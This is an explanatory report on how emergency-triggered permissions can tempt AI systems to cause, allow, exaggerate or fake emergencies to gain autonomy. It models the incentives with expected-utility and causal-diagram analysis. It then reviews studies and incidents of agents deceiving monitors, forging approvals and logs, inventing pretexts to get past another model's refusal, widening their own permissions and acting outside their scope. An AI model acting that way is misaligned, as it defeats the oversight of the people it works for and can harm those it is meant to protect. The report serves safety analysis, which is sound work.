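# Incentives for AI Systems to Cause, Exaggerate or Misreport Emergencies That Unlock Greater Autonomy

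## What is a conditional permission for an AI system?

A conditional permission is a rule that lets an artificial intelligence (AI) system take otherwise forbidden actions, or act without the human approval it would normally need, while a stated condition holds. The condition is usually an emergency. Similar rules exist for people, such as the one that lets an ambulance driver run a red light with a patient on board. An AI system, however, may be able to influence whether the condition holds, or whether the people in charge believe it does. If wider powers would help the system achieve its goals, the rule gives it a reason to cause an emergency, let one develop, exaggerate one or report one that does not exist.

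The running example is a defensive system, an AI system whose task is to protect people or networks from attack. Suppose a hospital group runs one. On an ordinary day, the system may act only inside the hospitals' own network, and someone on the security staff must approve each change. If it spots an infected laptop, it must ask before disconnecting it. Once the duty officer declares a severe attack, the system may act without approval, including outside the hospitals' network. It can isolate a whole ward's machines and disable the servers the attack is coming from. When the officer ends the declaration, the ordinary limits return.

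The declaration loosens limits on both the system's authority and its autonomy. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a cheat sheet for security managers, defines authority as what an AI agent may do and autonomy as how independently it may do it. Disabling a foreign server is new authority for the hospital system. The system could already isolate a ward with approval, so doing it without asking is new autonomy. A permission could loosen just one of these limits. For example, a hospital that only wanted faster reactions would not need to let the system act outside the hospital's network.

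### Why anyone would want such a rule

Defenders work under constraints that attackers ignore. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Dave Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". An intruder needs a working exploit and a way to stay hidden, while the hospital system needs somebody's consent as well as technical skill.

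The worry grows when both sides use very capable AI. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) compare a hostile AI with a defensive one that reliably does what its owners intend. Because the owners must obey the law, their AI in effect must obey it too. The hostile AI can spread to every server it manages to hack and hire people with stolen money. A defensive AI run by a private security company may have few legal options outside its client's own servers, which is roughly the hospital system's position on an ordinary day. The law-abiding side has advantages too, including legitimate funding, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, and the post leaves the overall balance uncertain. It mentions more permissive regulation for defensive AI as one way to relax the constraint, but warns that looser rules could themselves pose threats.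 A conditional permission is meant to apply the looser rules only when they are needed.

Defenders have run into limits during a real attack, though the case supports less than it first seems to. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes how an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained genuine attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours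 instead of the days it would normally have taken. In Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, said that defenders in an active incident cannot have their tools refusing to examine malicious code.

The obstacle there was an outside vendor's filter, not a lack of power to reach beyond Hugging Face's own network. The technical steps Hugging Face lists for ending the intrusion (closing the hole, rebuilding machines, replacing credentials) all concerned its own systems. It advises other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready before an incident, and adds that the episode is no argument against safety measures on hosted models. The episode therefore supports preparing in advance, but is at most weak evidence for emergency powers.

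Speed is a better argument for conditional permissions. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* recounts an incident, described by Microsoft, in which an AI agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for exposed credentials to extracting data from a cloud service that protects digital secrets. If the hospital's duty officer needs ten minutes to read and approve a request, the approval arrives after the data has gone. The essay notes that this is one observed case, not a measure of how fast such intrusions usually succeed. It concludes instead that institutions should refuse unauthorised requests where the data is stored, before anyone has identified a threat. A hospital that managed this would have less use for a conditional permission, though probably still some.

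Governments are already planning for cyber defence at machine speed. The NCSC wants AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes a design in which individual organisations control these agents, and Computer Weekly reports that the agents might not need human intervention to identify weaknesses and defend against them. Whoever builds such a shield will have to decide how much the agents may do in normal conditions and how much they may do during an attack.

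Japanese law gives human agencies a conditional permission. The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats* reports that since 1 October 2026 the police and the Self-Defence Forces may access and neutralise hostile servers, with final permission from an independent commission. *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense* explains that they may use these powers only when a serious cyber incident threatens or is under way, and a fast reaction is the only way to avert it or limit the damage.

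A looser precedent exists for machines. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists the weapons that the US military may develop without a special senior-level review, including operator-supervised systems that intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on military installations. This exemption links a degree of autonomy to a particular kind of event, as in the hospital example. But it covers a type of weapon in advance, so nobody has to activate it during an attack, and the directive that contains it excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities. The directive is an analogy here and does not govern systems like the hospital's.

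### The five links

A conditional permission works through a chain of five links.

1. The system's action. This covers whatever the system does, whatever it leaves undone, and whatever it writes in a report.
2. The emergency condition, which is the state of the world that is meant to justify the permission. For the hospitals, this is a severe attack actually under way.
3. The trigger, which is the signal or decision that in practice activates the permission. For the hospitals, it is the duty officer's declaration, and she relies mostly on a severity score that the defensive system itself calculates.
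4. The grant, which is the moment at which the wider permissions take effect.
5. The value of the grant to the system's goals, or how much better the system expects to do with the wider permissions than without them.

The trouble comes from the first link in the chain, because the system is acting the whole time and some of its actions affect the condition or the trigger. People who write such a rule tend to picture the chain starting at the second link, when criminals attack. The score then rises, the officer declares an emergency, and the system acts only at the end, when it uses its new powers.

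The condition for a permission is different from its trigger, and most of what follows depends on that distinction. A rule can't respond directly to "a severe attack", only to a sensor reading or somebody's decision, and either can be wrong. In Japan the condition is a serious incident that calls for a rapid response, while the trigger is the commission's approval. The trigger is most likely to fail to match the condition early in a crisis, when the people who must decide know least. *Infinite Potential*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise simulating a meeting of senior US security officials about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. In the hospitals, that kind of analysis comes from the same system that gains powers if the findings are alarming.

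### Why a system with a harmless goal might value the grant

A goal-directed system estimates the result of each possible action and favours the actions whose results it ranks higher. A utility function expresses that ranking by assigning each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes.

Because results are uncertain, the system has to compare averages, and the average for an action is its expected utility. To calculate it, take every outcome that might follow, multiply the utility of that outcome by its probability given the action, and add up the products. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use for their model agent, this is

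E[U ; a] = Σ p(o ; a) × U(a, o)

where a is the action, o is what the agent then observes, and p(o ; a) is the probability of that observation once the agent has taken the action. Suppose the hospital system's utility is just the number of machines working at the end of the day, out of 1,000. Installing an urgent update now has a 90% chance of leaving all 1,000 working and a 10% chance of leaving only 600, which gives 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 600 = 960. Waiting until midnight leaves 950 working for certain. The system updates now.

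In the formula, the probability of an outcome depends on the action. For a system under a conditional permission, one possible outcome is that the officer declares an emergency, so the system's choices can change the probability of that declaration.

Describing an AI system with a utility function is a modelling choice. Developers do not write an explicit utility function into the language models behind most current AI agents, and no single function may fit those agents' behaviour well. The argument still works under a weaker assumption, that the system fairly reliably picks actions whose predicted results serve its task and that its predictions include what it could do after receiving the permission.

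An instrumental reason to do something is that it helps with another goal. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the standard example, in which an advanced agent with the goal of making paperclips resists being switched off because it expects that fewer paperclips will exist if it is off. The agent has no separate goal of survival. A wish for wider permissions can arise in the same way, even from a goal that nobody would object to. If the hospital system cares only that the hospitals' machines keep working, it still has a reason to want the emergency permissions. Its ordinary permissions let it clean up after each attack, but with the emergency permissions it could also disable the attackers' servers and perhaps prevent next month's attack, so more machines would keep working.

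A benign goal is therefore not enough protection by itself. It may even make matters worse, since a system that cares a lot about preventing large attacks might accept a small one if that helped it prevent them. Whether this would serve its goal depends on the probabilities and the harms involved. The same kind of incentive can arise outside emergencies. Soares and colleagues showed that an agent with a shutdown button has a reason to get the button pressed if its utility after the press is set too high.

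### Four improper routes to the grant

The system can cause the emergency. Suppose a ransomware gang has been scanning the hospitals' network for weeks without finding a way in. The defensive system requests a firewall change, gives a routine reason, and gets approval. The change exposes an old records server, as the system foresaw, and within a day the gang has encrypted half the patient files. The severity score is accurate, and the duty officer is right to declare a severe attack. Everything from the second link onwards works as designed, and the only fault is that the system caused the condition.

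The system can also let a small incident grow by delaying its response. On a Friday evening, it notices malicious software on one laptop in the pharmacy. A prompt request to disconnect the laptop from the network would end the incident. The system files the request as low priority, nobody reads it until morning, and by then the software has spread to two hundred machines. From outside, this looks very much like ordinary slowness. A system that merely underrated the threat could leave exactly the same records, but its delay would not be an example of this behavior, because the prospect of gaining more autonomy played no part in its choice.

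A system that exaggerates an attack can set off the trigger without changing the attack itself. For example, an intruder takes over three machines in the accounts department, but the system reports thirty because it also counts every machine the intruder tried and failed to enter. The attack is real but less severe than the rule is meant to cover. The score still passes the threshold, and the officer makes her declaration.

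The system can also report an emergency that does not exist. When there is no intruder, it can write false entries into the activity logs, showing a burst of logins from abroad, and calculate from them a severity score high enough to activate the trigger.

If an AI system causes an attack or lets one grow, there are real victims and a real emergency for an inspector to find, even if the system then uses its new powers properly. When the system exaggerates or invents an attack, its reports do not match the facts, and the harm comes mainly from what it does with powers it should not have. Checking whether the attack is genuine could catch the forged logins but would miss the firewall case, because that attack is real. A system might also combine these routes, for example by letting three compromised machines become ten and then reporting thirty.

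All four routes differ from simply exceeding one's permissions. Suppose the hospital system finds an administrator's password and uses it to disable a server abroad when nobody has declared an emergency and the system has neither produced nor claimed one. It has broken the rule outright, and anyone who compares its activity with its permissions can see that. A system that takes one of the four routes waits until it is granted the extra permission, so disabling the same server is within the rules when it happens. The misconduct came earlier, in the firewall request, the low-priority flag, the count of thirty or the forged logs. Some of those acts break other rules, such as a ban on false reports, and some may break none. So an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment has exceeded its permissions, but it has taken one of the four routes only if it also produced or claimed an emergency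 that would have permitted it to leave.

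## When does such a permission give a system a reason to create or exaggerate an emergency?

A vacuum cleaner is a simple example of a machine that can have a reason to make trouble. In the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warn that if a designer scores the cleaner by the amount of dirt it collects, a clever machine will bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up. In a later version of the example, in the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, the machine repeatedly dumps its dirt back on the floor and cleans it up again through an eight-hour shift. The chapter recommends scoring the result the owner wants, for example by awarding a point for each clean square of floor at each moment.

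A hospital group would repeat the mistake if it scored its defensive system by the number of attacks repelled, because the system would then gain from attacks even without any special permission. But scoring the right result is not enough if the system also has a conditional permission. Suppose a cleaner earns points for clean squares anywhere in the house, but may enter the study, which has twenty dirty squares, only after the four-square hall becomes filthy. Dumping dirt in the hall lowers its score by a few points for a few minutes, but lets it clean the study. A hospital system whose only goal is working machines is in a similar position if it may enter the attackers' servers only during an emergency.

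### When it pays to cause an emergency or let one happen

The inequalities and numbers below are original to this report, not taken from published work. They apply the expected-utility formula to the chain of events from the system's action to the grant of greater autonomy.

Suppose that an emergency always brings the grant and that nothing else does. Let N be the system's score when there is no emergency and the ordinary limits apply, and E its score when there is an emergency and the permission applies. If the probability of an emergency is p, the system expects

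(1 − p) × N + p × E

Now take an act, such as the careless firewall change, that raises this probability by d and costs the system c in effort or later trouble. With the act, the system expects

(1 − p − d) × N + (p + d) × E − c

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves d × (E − N) − c. The act therefore pays when

d × (E − N) > c

The incentive depends on how much the act adds to the probability of an emergency, and on whether the system does better in an emergency with wide powers than in normal conditions without them. It doesn't depend on how common emergencies already are, because the original probability p has dropped out.

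The table gives invented scores for the hospital system, in units of its own goals.

| Situation | Ordinary limits | Emergency permission |
|---|---|---|
| No emergency | 100 | 130 |
| Mild incident | 85 | 120 |
| Severe emergency | 40 | 80 |

Whoever writes the rule will probably compare the scores in the bottom row, where the permission raises the score in a severe emergency from 40 to 80. That is a good argument for having the permission. A system deciding whether to cause that emergency would instead compare the 100 it scores on a quiet day with the 80 it would score afterwards. Causing the emergency would lower its score by 20, so it has no reason to do it.

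The mild incident is more worrying. If the severity score is sensitive enough for a mild incident to set off the trigger, the system gains 20 units, moving from 100 to 120. In the example of the infected pharmacy laptop, if filing the request as low priority raises the chance of a declared incident from 10% to 60%, the delay is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 units to the system. The system may lose almost nothing by waiting, since waiting takes no effort and looks like ordinary slowness.

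The duty officer might decline to declare an emergency, which would leave the system with an incident and no extra powers. The system would then score 85 for a mild incident, so causing one raises its expected score only if the chance of a declaration is above 3 in 7, or about 43%. A severe emergency is not worth causing even if a declaration is certain.

The hospital could respond by raising the threshold so that mild incidents no longer count. Letting one happen would then lower the system's score by 15 units. But the change would also give the system a reason to exaggerate, because it scores 85 when handling a mild incident under ordinary limits and would score 120 if the officer believed the incident was severe.

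### When a false report pays

A false report does no damage to the machines, so the system can collect the whole value of the permission. Inventing an attack on a quiet day takes it from 100 to 130, a gain of 30. Against this stands the risk that somebody catches the lie. A false report pays when

(chance that the officer believes it) × (gain from the permission) > (chance that somebody catches it) × (penalty)

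The penalty has to lower the system's own score, as a month with narrower powers would, so a reprimand that doesn't affect anything the system's goals depend on counts as zero.

Suppose the officer believes the report 60% of the time and catches the system the other 40%. The expected gain from lying is 0.6 × 30 = 18. With a penalty of 40, the expected loss is 16, so lying gains the system 2 on average. Raising the penalty to 60 increases the expected loss to 24, so lying loses 6 on average. The break-even penalty is 45.

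These figures assume that the officer treats every report she disbelieves as a lie. If she attributes half of them to honest error, the chance of catching the system falls to 20%, the break-even penalty doubles to 90, and a penalty of 60 is no longer enough to deter it. The quality and frequency of checks therefore matter as much as the size of the penalty.

Exaggeration is harder to deter than invention, because anyone who investigates will find a real intruder. Suppose this raises the chance that the system is believed to 80%. Exaggerating an existing mild incident then has an expected gain of 0.8 × 35 = 28 and an expected penalty of 0.2 × 60 = 12. The system could even let a small incident happen to make its exaggeration credible. The expected score for doing so is 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × (85 − 60) = 101, slightly more than the 100 for a quiet day. So a penalty that deters pure invention can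 fail to deter a system from allowing a small incident and then exaggerating it.

Soares and colleagues have a more general objection to penalties. An agent that would still gain by misleading its programmers has a reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. For example, the hospital system could call the machines in its inflated count "affected", a word vague enough that the claim might not qualify as a lie.

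### How much of the damage the system counts

A severe emergency deters the hospital system only because the system counts the damage. The permission is worth 30 on a quiet day (130 − 100), but the severe emergency does 50 units of damage even when the permission is in force (130 − 80), so E − N is −20.

Now suppose the operators ignore the damage when they score the system, for instance by counting only the hostile servers it disables. Its score would be 130 with the permission and 100 without it, whatever happened to the hospitals. Causing even the severe emergency would therefore raise its score by 30. Soares and colleagues' agent, which is rewarded too much when its shutdown button is pressed, has the same kind of reason to do harm, since harm may persuade its programmers to press the button.

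A system may also give the damage only partial weight. If that weight is w, causing the severe emergency is worth 30 − 50w, which is positive whenever w is below 0.6. A system that gives patients half the weight they deserve would therefore still cause the disaster if it could do so easily. Causing the mild incident is worth 30 − 10w, so the incentive would remain unless w reached 3. Caring about damage therefore protects much better against large emergencies than against small ones.

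### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to look for such incentives before anyone has numbers. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which one node stands for the agent's decision, another for its utility, and the rest for facts about the world. Arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if it matters to its expected utility how its decision affects X, leaving aside everything else the decision affects. In symbols, the condition is

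E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal policy, given what the agent observes. Here U(X_d) is the utility when X takes the value that a decision d would have given it and the agent's actual decision otherwise stands.

They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to utility. Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have a reason to make users more emotional and hence more predictable. The proposed repair is to score the system on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer helps. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked without the influence of earlier posts.

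For the hospital system, at least three paths matter:

- action → attack → declaration → grant → working machines
- action → report → declaration → grant → working machines
- action → attack → working machines

The top path covers emergencies that the system causes or lets grow, and the middle path covers reports that it exaggerates or invents. The bottom path gives the system a reason to defend against attacks, because stopping an attack keeps machines working. If a designer cut every path through the attack, the system would be harmless but would have no reason to defend the hospitals.

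The criterion cannot show whether the system would rather have an attack or prevent one, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it does not help compare the strength of incentives. The designer must also know the causal relationships in advance. The diagram shows where an incentive could arise, but numbers like those in the table are still needed to determine its direction.

One proposed remedy, making the system indifferent, works at the end of the chain by correcting the utility function so that the system expects the same score whether or not the chosen event happens. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, a paper on systems that accept shutdown, note that such methods remove the system's incentive to control a shutdown instruction.

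Placing the trigger outside the system's influence means preventing its reports from affecting whether an emergency is declared, perhaps by relying on sensors the system cannot tamper with. The system could still trigger a declaration by causing a real attack, since a useful trigger has to respond to real attacks. Everitt and colleagues also distinguish between variables an agent can influence and those it would only benefit from controlling. A protected trigger is the second kind, so the old incentive would return if the system later found a way to tamper with the sensors.

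Checking reports weakens the arrow from a false report to a declaration, and penalising false reports adds a new path to utility, through detection, that has the opposite effect. Neither measure removes an arrow completely. Which path has the larger effect depends on the inequality for false reports.

If a system is denied the permission when it caused the emergency itself, an attack it arranged would not unlock the wider powers, but an attack by outsiders still would. Somebody has to tell the two kinds of attack apart, which would be hard in a case like the pharmacy laptop.

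### If the system shares its designers' aims

One reply is that a well-designed system would care about the patients and would not want to lie. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent may not pursue something even if it would help the agent reach its goals. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A defensive system with similar values would not open the firewall or forge the logs.

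Thorstad argues against a much bigger claim, that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He admits that he may sometimes bend his scruples. Marking a request as low priority on a Friday evening is closer to bending a scruple than to robbing a bank, so his argument is less reassuring about this kind of misreporting than about catastrophe.

The objection has a stronger version. If the designers valued outcomes exactly as the table does, they would give the system its wide powers all the time, since 130 is the highest score in it. They don't, because they also care about things the table leaves out, such as the law, the owners of foreign servers, and the chance that the system is wrong and nobody is there to stop it. Suppose the system shared those concerns and subtracted 36 from its score whenever it had the wide powers. The scores in the permission column would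 then be 94, 84 and 44. The permission would benefit the system only in a severe emergency, as the designers intended, and the system would lower its score by causing, allowing or inventing any incident in the table.

So the objection holds completely for a system that shares all of its designers' aims, including their reasons for restricting it. But designers who could confirm that they had such a system would need the rule much less, because the system would hold back without it. They need the rule most when they are unsure, and then they cannot rely on the objection.

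A system with good aims can also make bad estimates. Carey and Everitt review a design in which an AI system tries to serve a person's values, which it learns by watching their behavior. Such a system can still ignore instructions if its initial assumptions about those values are wrong. Similarly, a hospital system could give patients' welfare full weight, underestimate how much two hundred infected machines would harm them, and choose the delay.

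### If the system does not maximise anything stable

The inequalities assume an agent that pursues a fixed score. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the usual justification, that any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The paper adds that a serious drawback of this classical picture is its assumption of unlimited computing power. It is also doubtful that today's language models have preferences orderly enough to satisfy the axioms.

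*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested models on 100 statements describing outcomes, each in seven versions graded from least to most desirable. The models chose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a more desirable version less often than a less desirable one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this standard for 41.3% of the statements without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 74.3% with reasoning. The test is strict, because a single small dip means failure for that statement, but the results count against the idea that the model holds a consistent score for each outcome.

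A model with consistent preferences may still not act on them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that seven models made consistent choices between outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better work in 76.8% of comparisons. A model that picks "wider permissions" in a questionnaire might therefore do nothing to get them. The comparison with the hospital is loose, though, because the sponsor's money didn't help the models write, whereas wider permissions would help the system do its own task.

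Models do seem more likely to use an option when it helps with their task. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models short workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team without approval. The models took shortcuts in only 5.1% of 1,680 runs. But when the researchers blocked the official route, forbidden shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Models took permitted shortcuts 7.6 percentage points more often when they were useful than when they were useless. The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning. No task offered powers that a crisis would unlock, so the experiment supports only one step of the argument, that models tend to use what helps them finish a task.

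Because of this objection, the inequalities can't be read as predictions of what a particular language model will do. The objection also makes bad behaviour harder to interpret. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that assuming perfect maximisation may lead people to mistake reasoning errors for preferences. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes failures caused by consistently pursuing the wrong objective from failures caused by inconsistency, which resemble industrial accidents. A single late request about one laptop could be either kind of failure. If delays were repeatedly found in incidents where the system could gain the emergency permission, and were rare in other incidents, accident would be a less convincing explanation. A system could show this pattern without having a stable utility function.

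### If the task is short

A system whose task will end soon has little use for long-lasting autonomy. Suppose the 30 units that the permission is worth on a quiet day build up evenly over thirty days. A system whose task ends in three days would gain only 3 units. With the 60% chance of being believed used above, its expected gain from a false alarm would be 1.8 units, and almost any real downside would outweigh that.

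But a short horizon also weakens deterrence. If the penalty is a month of narrower powers that begins after the task has ended, it doesn't affect anything the system values. The expected penalty is then zero, against a gain of 1.8 units, so the system again has a reason to lie. To deter such a system, the penalty has to begin before the task ends or affect something else the system values.

Formal work on power-seeking does not settle how long a horizon has to be. Thorstad discusses a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues that compares actions by the range of futures they open up. Roughly, if one action opens a range that includes a copy of everything another action makes possible, it is the better choice under at least as many ways of assigning rewards to states as the other action is. The result holds however heavily the agent discounts later rewards. Turner and colleagues also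 suggest that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but this is a conjecture about agents that barely discount the future. Thorstad also objects that counting possible reward assignments is little help in predicting how any one agent will behave. The answer for the hospital system therefore depends on its task and how long that task lasts.

Even a short task can give a system a reason to create or exaggerate an emergency if the permission would help it finish the task. The tasks in *Instrumental Choices* were all short, and forbidden shortcuts still became much more common once the official route was closed. If the hospital system has to stop an intrusion tonight and can do so only by disabling a server abroad, it has a reason to exaggerate the attack, even if its work ends in the morning.

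## Have AI systems been seen doing this?

Public reports up to December 2026 seem to contain no clear case of a deployed AI system causing, exaggerating or inventing an emergency to gain wider powers. The closest evidence is a staged test in which an agent got access from a more privileged agent by claiming an emergency. AI agents have often done related things, some of which seem to support the argument but don't.

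Suppose the hospital system has disabled a server abroad, and investigators want to know whether the conditional permission led it to do so. If the system caused or forged the attack that led to the declaration, the case is direct evidence for the argument. If it falsely claimed that the duty officer had approved the action, it faked an authorisation, but the lie did not depend on the state of the network. If it disabled the server without any excuse, it exceeded its permissions and might have done the same under a rule with no emergency clause.

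### A staged emergency

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, wanted to know whether fairly cheap tests could predict which models would escape human control. They scored 13 models from 0 to 1 on misaligned motive (M), on the capability to do harm (C) and on evading monitors (E), and multiplied the results:

risk score = M × C × E

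A model with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 would get a total of 0.12, and a zero on any of them would make the total zero. The actual totals ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

They then tested the models in 20 simulated scenarios with 20 cases each. A case counted as a failure only if the model carried out the harmful aim without being detected by a monitor, the older OpenAI model GPT-4.1. The correlation between a model's risk score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This is high but based on only 13 points. When they compared individual models on individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57.

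In the written description of one scenario, an agent with few permissions invents a system fault, uses it to persuade an agent with administrator rights to grant it more and more access, and finally has the logs deleted. The invented emergency is much like the one in the forged-login example, with the administrator agent in the duty officer's place.

The one transcript that Huang and colleagues print from this scenario is less clear-cut. The prompt tells the agent, a model called MiniMax-M2.5, that a top-priority incident is spreading through the company's systems and that the normal queue for access is 48 hours behind. It also tells the agent to get access to a database through the other agent within ten minutes. The agent made up a false explanation of why it needed help, then copied the database. So it exploited an emergency that the prompt had supplied, and the printed transcript contains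 no statement that an incident would entitle it to the database.

Huang and colleagues plot each model's failure rate on this scenario but do not tabulate the rates. The closest figure in their text is for Qwen3.5-27B, an Alibaba model, which failed in 22% of cases across the five scenarios where several AI systems work together, including this one. Attempts that the monitor noticed did not count as failures, so the model may have tried more often than that. When the researchers told the monitor which kinds of evasion this model was best at, the rate fell to 17%.

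The prompts often supplied the motive as well as the incident. One told the agent to justify all its actions so that an obsolete compliance system could not stop it gaining control. Another directly instructed the agent to hoard a piece of malicious software. These results show how models behave when encouraged to misbehave, but they are much weaker evidence of how a model would behave with ordinary instructions and a conditional permission it was not encouraged to misuse. Qwen3.5-27B scored no higher than 0.3 on the separate tests for power-seeking, low enough that Huang and colleagues did not target that trait when they retrained the model to improve its motives.

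Pushing also worked better on some models than on others. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which has similar capabilities, failed more often. So whether a model will use a false emergency probably depends on how its developer trained it as well as how capable it is.

### What users have posted

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) presents the largest collection of behaviour that no experimenter arranged. The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for screenshots and shared conversations in which an AI system seemed to act deceptively or against its user's wishes. A language model screened the posts, leaving 183,420 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026, and a stronger model scored these from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents with a score of at least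 5. Most of them, 516, scored exactly 5, the score for evidence that is partial, minor or somewhat doubtful.

In some incidents, agents widened their own permissions. One coding agent gave itself write access to files it was only supposed to read. Another, which its user had limited to making plans, reportedly started a second agent that could carry them out. Neither summary describes the agent claiming exceptional circumstances, so these incidents only show agents exceeding their permissions.

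In another case, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then told the user that the user had written the message. Claude faked the authorisation without faking an emergency. Under a conditional permission, this would be like the hospital system writing the duty officer's declaration for her.

In two incidents, AI agents came closer to inventing a condition. One agent, whose job was to spot posts that were becoming popular, sent its user alerts with made-up view counts, without having looked anything up, and continued after the user caught it. These false alarms did not give the agent any new powers. In the other incident, Google's Gemini refused on safety grounds to transcribe a video for a Claude coding agent. The agent asked again with an invented accessibility reason, and Gemini complied. The agent did make up a reason for an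 exception, but the reason was not an emergency, and the agent gained a transcript rather than lasting powers. The only evidence for this incident is one user's post.

Public posts are a poor guide to how often any of this happens. People tend to post dramatic events, many professionals cannot share what happens at work, and technology enthusiasts are overrepresented on X. Nobody knows how many uneventful conversations took place alongside the 698 incidents. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use of agents or changes in reporting could explain the rise. They also find it hard to tell scheming from malfunction.

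For conditional permissions, the bias also means that the method would miss most cases of an AI system letting an incident grow, even if such cases were common. A user may never suspect anything when an agent files a request as low priority on a Friday evening, and a screenshot of that request would be less striking than one of a forged approval.

### Agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026

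Most of the well-known incidents of 2026 were scope violations, in which agents acted outside the limits of their task. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, review several, including the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents had found a shortcut to the answers in a cybersecurity test. They attacked the company mainly to learn how the test's grader worked, so they could make their results look legitimate.

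None of this involved an emergency clause. However, some of the agents developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. A defensive system whose logs feed a severity score would need much the same skill to fake an attack. One agent also acknowledged in its reasoning that the action was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible. Peers doing it. We should continue." That resembles an appeal to necessity, although nobody had offered the agent an exception for necessity.

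Some violations may result as much from unclear rules as from disobedience. In another incident in July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, according to a technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI says the agents were authorised to attack only a simulated network, but nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use their internet access. AISI says the lack of explicit instructions may have contributed.

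AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entirely inside a simulation, with the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. AISI warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

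Astra often asked first whether it was allowed to attack, and an automated reply left the decision to its judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. This comes close to claiming an authorisation that nobody gave, though a person who got the same reply might also feel free to go ahead. Astra also deceived people about danger by using fake accounts to argue that accurate security warnings were wrong, but this played down a danger rather than exaggerating an emergency.

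OpenAI's own safety document for Astra is more favourable, saying that the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, or about one per 1,600 tasks, while Sol received 73. The two sets of results are compatible because ordinary coding work gives a model far fewer occasions to attack anything than a cyber challenge does. One of Astra's flags was for enabling every available action, switching off the approval of each step, and then scheduling an automated job. The model had given itself the kind of autonomy that a conditional permission grants, although there was no emergency and it had not claimed one.

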